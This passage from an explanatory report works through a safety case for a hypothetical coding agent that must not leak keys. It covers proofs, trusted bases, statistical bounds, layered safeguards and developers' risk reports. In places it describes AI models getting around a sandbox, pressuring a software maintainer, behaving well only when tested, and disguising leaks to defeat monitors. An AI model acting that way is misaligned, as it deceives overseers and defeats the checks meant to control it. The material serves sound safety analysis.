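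kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a night-long attack on a compression library verified in Lean. The experimenter gave Claude the code without its theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified, and Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result. In 105 million runs, the library's own code had no memory errors. Claude did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, and no theorem had ruled it out.

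The gateway could have the same weakness. Suppose the list A includes every address at a large cloud provider because the company stores its own files there. Anyone can rent an address from that provider. The proof that the gateway contacts only hosts in A would still be correct, but the agent could send a key to an attacker who had rented one of those addresses.

Supporters of verification reply that a specification is at least short enough to examine. Leip points out that people have to check only the statements, which are much smaller than the proofs. The company can also test its specification, for example by asking engineers to leak a dummy key without breaking any written rule and counting each success as a fault in the specification. This is good practice, but like any search for failures, it cannot show that the specification is complete.

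### When the trusted base fails

The other bug in the compression library was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs as they run. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly, so it was part of their trusted base.

Every verified system has a trusted base, which its proof assumes is correct. The developers' list for SP1, which the Ethereum Foundation reviewed, includes the correctness of Lean's kernel, of the program that extracts the system into Lean and of a translation of the RISC-V manual. It also includes less usual assumptions, about the consistency of memory and the mechanism that joins results proved about separate components. Someone told only that the system is "formally verified" would not guess any of this. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the phrase to mean many different things, and no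 longer takes it as much reason for confidence.

Software can also be labelled verified when the proofs cover only part of it. In February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which promotes its verified code as high-assurance. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes. This is one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

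The base also includes hardware. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploits a side effect of how processors save time. It can read data that correct software had kept private. A proof that models only the results of each instruction does not cover such side effects.

Some parts of the base can be made smaller or checked twice. Leip's team works on machine code so that the proof does not depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine code. Lean's developers invite others to write their own kernels and compare the results, since a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in one of them. Many proofs also rely on the same kernel or processor model, so many users share the effort of finding errors in it. These replies are convincing for proof checkers, which are small and heavily used, but weaker for the parts specific to one company.

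Configuration is probably the most dangerous of those. A mistaken setting connected Claude models to the internet in four incidents, and proofs about the sandbox software would not have helped if they assumed correct settings. The company should include the settings in what it proves, or have a separate program check them before every session. It could also try to reach the internet from inside each new sandbox, which takes seconds.

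### Harm through people and the physical world

An agent can get around limits enforced by software by persuading a person. The coding agent could tell an employee that a customer urgently needs a file, and the employee could email it from a machine outside the sandbox. The company can specify which people the agent may contact, and verified software can enforce that. But nobody has a mathematical description of a misleading message to verify software against. In the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer with the kind of text that many legitimate agents send.

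Critics of guaranteed safe AI make a broader version of this objection. They argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Their example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

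Biology is harder still. The critics say that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require something like a simulation of a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell.

Defenders reply that they need to prove only narrower claims, for example that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens or that a machine cannot be unlocked without the right credentials. Neither proof requires a model of the human body. The reply works for those examples, which are much like the gateway and its list of hosts. It does not show how to prove that an AI system causes no harm, because a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed would pass the check. A manufacturer could prove that its synthesiser compares every order with the list, but it would still depend on biologists to decide what belongs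 there.

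## Assembling the evidence and judging the claim

The coding company has four kinds of evidence: a bound from clean test sessions, an estimate from token probabilities, a clean search of the agent's internals, and proofs about the software around it. None of them alone shows that the agent leaks a key in at most 1 in 10 million sessions. A *safety case* is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim and states the argument's assumptions.

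The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they later spread to aviation, defence and cars. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. The objective must be an outcome, so a list of the good practices a developer followed is not a safety case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they give false assurance.

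A common fault is to attach evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. Feakins and colleagues found this in a published template for AI, in the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The coding company would make the same mistake if it wrote "the agent does not leak keys" and cited 30,000 clean sessions. It would have left out the steps a critic would attack, which are that the detector catches leaks and that the test sessions resemble real ones.

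### A safety case for the coding agent

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the remaining risk, and finally ask someone with authority to accept or reject what is left. The company can follow the same order. The broker keeps registered keys away from the agent. A search program then removes keys from everything that enters the agent's machine, including files, web pages and employees' messages. If a key still gets through, the company relies on the agent not to send it outside.

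The agent can send a key only if it has seen the key or guessed it, and the chance of guessing is negligible. Any key it has seen must have got past the search. Therefore

leak rate ≤ (share of sessions in which the search misses a key) × (share of *those* sessions in which the agent sends the key outside)

This product does not require the two failures to be independent, because the second factor is the agent's leak rate in sessions where the search has already failed.

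The company needs two more tests to get the remaining numbers. It picks 30,000 sessions at random, runs a slower, more thorough search over everything that entered the machine, and finds no live keys. It then plants a dummy key in each of 30,000 other sessions and runs the agent, and the detector finds no leaks. The detector had earlier caught 400 of 500 known leaks. The company divides its 5% error allowance equally among the three measurements.

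1. The search misses a key in at most 1.4 in 10,000 sessions.
2. The agent produces a detectable leak in at most 1.4 in 10,000 sessions with a planted key. The detector catches at least 76% of leaks, so the true rate is at most 1.8 in 10,000.
3. Multiplying the two rates gives an upper bound of about 1 in 40 million, a quarter of the company's limit.

The company has examined 60,000 sessions instead of 30 million. It has paid for the difference with assumptions.

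| Step in the argument | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every outgoing message passes through the gateway, where the detector can read it | Proved | Proofs about the gateway and the isolation of the machine |
| The agent learns nothing about keys that only the broker holds | Proved | Noninterference proof |
| The search misses a key in at most 1.4 in 10,000 sessions | Statistically bounded | No keys found in 30,000 random sessions |
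| The agent sends a missed key outside at most 1.8 times in 10,000 | Statistically bounded | No detected leaks with 30,000 planted keys |
| The agent does not behave well only in tests | Estimated | A clean search of its internals, which leaves a suspicion of 2.2% |
| Planted keys resemble the keys that the search misses | Assumed | Engineers' judgement |
| The thorough search finds every key that the ordinary one missed | Assumed | Engineers' judgement |
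| Future sessions resemble the sampled ones | Assumed | Comparison of recent logs with older ones |
| The settings, hardware model and proof checker are correct | Assumed | Checks before each session, and wide use of the checker |

The table does not include the estimate of 1 in 50 million from token probabilities, and the argument does not depend on it. The estimate agrees with the bound, which is mildly reassuring, but it could be wrong by a factor of 50.

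The assumption about planted keys is probably the weakest. If the search misses compressed keys in the new configuration files, which the agent always makes public, and nobody planted a key in such a file, the second factor could be 1 instead of 1.8 in 10,000. The company would then have only the bound on the search, which allows about 1,400 leaks a year.

The possibility of a hidden tendency is also serious. If there is a 2.2% chance that the agent will send out every key it sees in real use, the bound on the search still allows about 30 expected leaks a year. Reducing this to one a year would require a search that misses a key in at most 1 in 217,000 sessions, which the company could show with about 650,000 clean sessions. Checking those sessions requires only the thorough search program, with no new runs of the agent. Improving the search is a better use of money than testing the agent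 again because the search works equally well whether or not the agent has this tendency.

Doubt about the proofs also uses up some of the limit. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overlooked route used up all of it. The measured risk now takes a quarter, so the company would have to put the chance of an overlooked route at no more than about 1 in 1,300. The person who accepts the remaining risk should know that this number is a judgement rather than a test result.

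### Combining safeguards

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this as defence in depth, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use and further protections after release. Suppose the coding company adds a filter and a monitoring model to its gateway, and each misses 1 leak in 100. If their misses are independent, 1 leak in 10,000 gets past both, but without evidence of independence the company can claim only that no more than 1 in 100 does.

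Reliability engineers often describe the cases in between with a *beta factor*, the share β of each safeguard's misses that come from a shared cause. If each safeguard misses a share m of leaks, then approximately

both miss = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m at 1 in 100, a β of 5% raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. At 10% the rate is about 1 in 900, and at 50% about 1 in 200. Shared causes soon account for most joint misses, so making each safeguard slightly better helps less than making the two more different.

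To look for shared causes, the company can first list everything that both safeguards depend on. The filter and the monitor may read the same log, run on the same server, or use one setting that switches both off. Two monitoring models may share a base model or training data. The safeguards' builders may also have worked from the same examples of leaks, in which case both safeguards may miss a compressed key. The company can then break each shared item in a copy of the system and see which safeguards stop working.

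The most direct test is to run both safeguards on the same planted leaks. In 1,000 planted leaks, independent safeguards would jointly miss 0.1 on average, and two or more in only about one in 200 such tests. With a β of 50%, the company should expect about five joint misses. If the pair misses none of the 1,000, the joint miss rate is at most 1 in 330 at 95% confidence, whether or not the safeguards are independent. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 planted leaks, but the company has to run the second safeguard only on the 300 or so that the first one misses, which makes the test practical when the second safeguard is a person.

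These rates are averages over the leaks the testers planted. An agent trying to smuggle out a key can look for a disguise that defeats both safeguards, and if it finds one, it could succeed every time. Against such an agent, the company has to rely on the broker and the search, which prevent the agent from getting the key.

A safeguard can also fail because it is switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. A safety case that relied on the filters would have been wrong for all of that traffic, however well the filters had performed in tests. The coding company can guard against this by sending a dummy key through the live filter every hour and pausing the agent if the key gets through.

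### Updating the claim after release

Real use provides evidence that tests cannot, because the sessions come from the deployment distribution. A year of 10 million sessions with no detected leaks gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million, so reaching the target takes three such years if the model doesn't change and the detector misses nothing. With a detector that caught 400 of 500 known leaks, it takes almost five. Few companies keep a model that long, so this record will mostly serve as a check on the safety case.

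The company should decide in advance how it will respond to a leak. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million, the agent has a 22% chance of at least one leak in a quarter, but only a 2.6% chance of two or more. One leak is therefore compatible with the claim, while two in a quarter are good grounds for withdrawing it. However, even a single leak defeats the safety case if it comes from a compressed file that the search ignored, because the assumption about planted keys is then false.

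A clean record is also good evidence only if all the records were checked. In Anthropic's investigation of four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet, the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained the fourth. Staff found that set while assembling material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

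The larger scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four shows only that the scan's catch rate is at least 47% at 95% confidence, and less than that if its designers had the four incidents in mind. The coding company should plant many more examples in its logs. It should also compare the number of sessions the detector scanned with the number on the agent's bills, to find any sessions that never reached the logs.

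Some changes to the system void part of the evidence.

| Change | Evidence to collect again | Evidence that still holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version or further training | Planted-key test, estimates, search of the internals | Proofs, bound on the search for keys |
| New instructions or sampling temperature | Planted-key test, estimates | Proofs, bound on the search for keys |
| New tool | Planted-key test, bound on the search if the tool brings in data, gateway proof if the tool has its own route out | Broker proof |
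| New code or settings in the gateway or broker | Proofs about the changed part | Bound on the search for keys |
| New file type, department or group of customers | Planted-key test, bound on the search for keys | Proofs |
| New detector | Catch rate, and a fresh scan of stored sessions | Proofs, bound on the search for keys |

At $1 a session, repeating the planted-key test for a new model costs $30,000, compared with $30 million for 30 million sessions. A safety case that relies little on the model's behaviour is therefore much cheaper to keep up to date.

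### What developers and regulators do

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

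In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The documented safety case covers alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a new problem that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. 卜 does not list a maximum probability of harm among the requirements.

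Anthropic's risk reports look more like finished safety cases. The misalignment section of the August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, several with sub-claims. For example, Anthropic considers "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, and thinks it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as low.

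Ratings in words are hard to combine. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards contain it, which leaves a 2% chance of uncontained misalignment. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 75%, which leaves 0.025%, 80 times less. The claims can also fail together. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misconduct from its oversight, and much of the later argument treats the absence of observed misconduct as evidence. If the first claim is wrong, that evidence loses most of its value.

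Anthropic lists several reservations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, which could easily share blind spots with the Claude models under assessment.

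METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its reviews show that a conclusion can be right even when the published case for it is poor. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests because it judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. By November it was less comfortable with Anthropic's position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

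Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on much less evidence, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

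The law requires documents of this kind but sets no maximum risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no probability threshold.

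The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define measurable tiers of risk, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and explain to regulators why the remaining risk is acceptable. They may give their estimates in numbers or words, and they choose their own criteria for acceptance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company applies both sets of rules. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around the company's oversight.

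None of the main conclusions or requirements in these documents sets a numerical bound on how often a dangerous event can happen. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises developers' frameworks for promising to reduce risk "to an acceptable level" without defining "acceptable". Its example is a model at OpenAI that got around its sandbox. The company paused internal use, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring, but according to the post, there was no formal standard for that decision.

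Describing a risk in words rather than numbers is reasonable for catastrophes that have never happened, where a precise number could be little more than a guess, but it is harder to defend for events that developers can count. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts give an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 per transcript, if the transcripts are independent and the scan missed nothing. All four incidents in all 481 million transcripts would give 1 in 53 million. The second figure looks far better only because the larger scan deliberately included many records in which internet access was unlikely. A developer who published such a bound would have to justify the choice of denominator, and readers would learn a good deal from that justification.

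Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI mostly begin when the model is finished, and amount to the developer saying that it tested the model and found nothing wrong. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

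OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this, since they apply during training and require someone to argue the other side. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar will behave, but nobody can calculate from a description of a model's training how often it will leak keys. Early decisions provide the best evidence when they concern parts that people designed, such as the broker. Feakins and colleagues also leave the question of numbers open. The top-level goal in their worked example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no rate or time period, so a reviewer could not say how much evidence would be enough.

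### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can use these questions on the coding company's safety case or on a developer's published report.

| Question | Fault that it exposes |
| --- | --- |
| Would two people who applied the definition of the event to the same 50 sessions agree on every one? | The event is too vague to count |
| Is each number an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate? | The developer presents a failed search for problems as a limit on how common they are |
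| What is one trial, and how many of the trials are unrelated? | Near-copies of the same task inflate the sample |
| Who fixed the sample size, and when? | The team stopped at a lucky moment or left out earlier runs |
| How many known failures did the detector catch, and who invented them? | The detector misses failures, or recognises only the kinds its builders imagined |
| Which kinds of session in this month's traffic were absent from the test? | A trigger that is common in use was rare in testing |
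| How well can the model tell the tests from real use? | The model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
| How far off was the estimation method on events common enough to count? | Nobody has checked the estimate against a known rate |
| What harmful action would still satisfy the specification? | The proof is correct, but the company proved the wrong property |
| Who checked the settings on the live system, and when? | The proof assumes a configuration that is not in use |
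| Where the argument multiplies two small numbers, did someone measure the second in cases where the first safeguard had failed? | The safeguards have a shared cause of failure |
| When did each safeguard last stop a planted event in the live system? | A safeguard is switched off |
| Does the number of sessions scanned match the number that ran? | Some sessions never reached the detector |
| What has changed since the developer collected the evidence? | The evidence describes an earlier system |
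| What result would make the developer withdraw the claim? | The claim is too loose for any evidence to refute |
| What could the outside reviewers see, and who could stop them from publishing? | The review is less independent than it appears |
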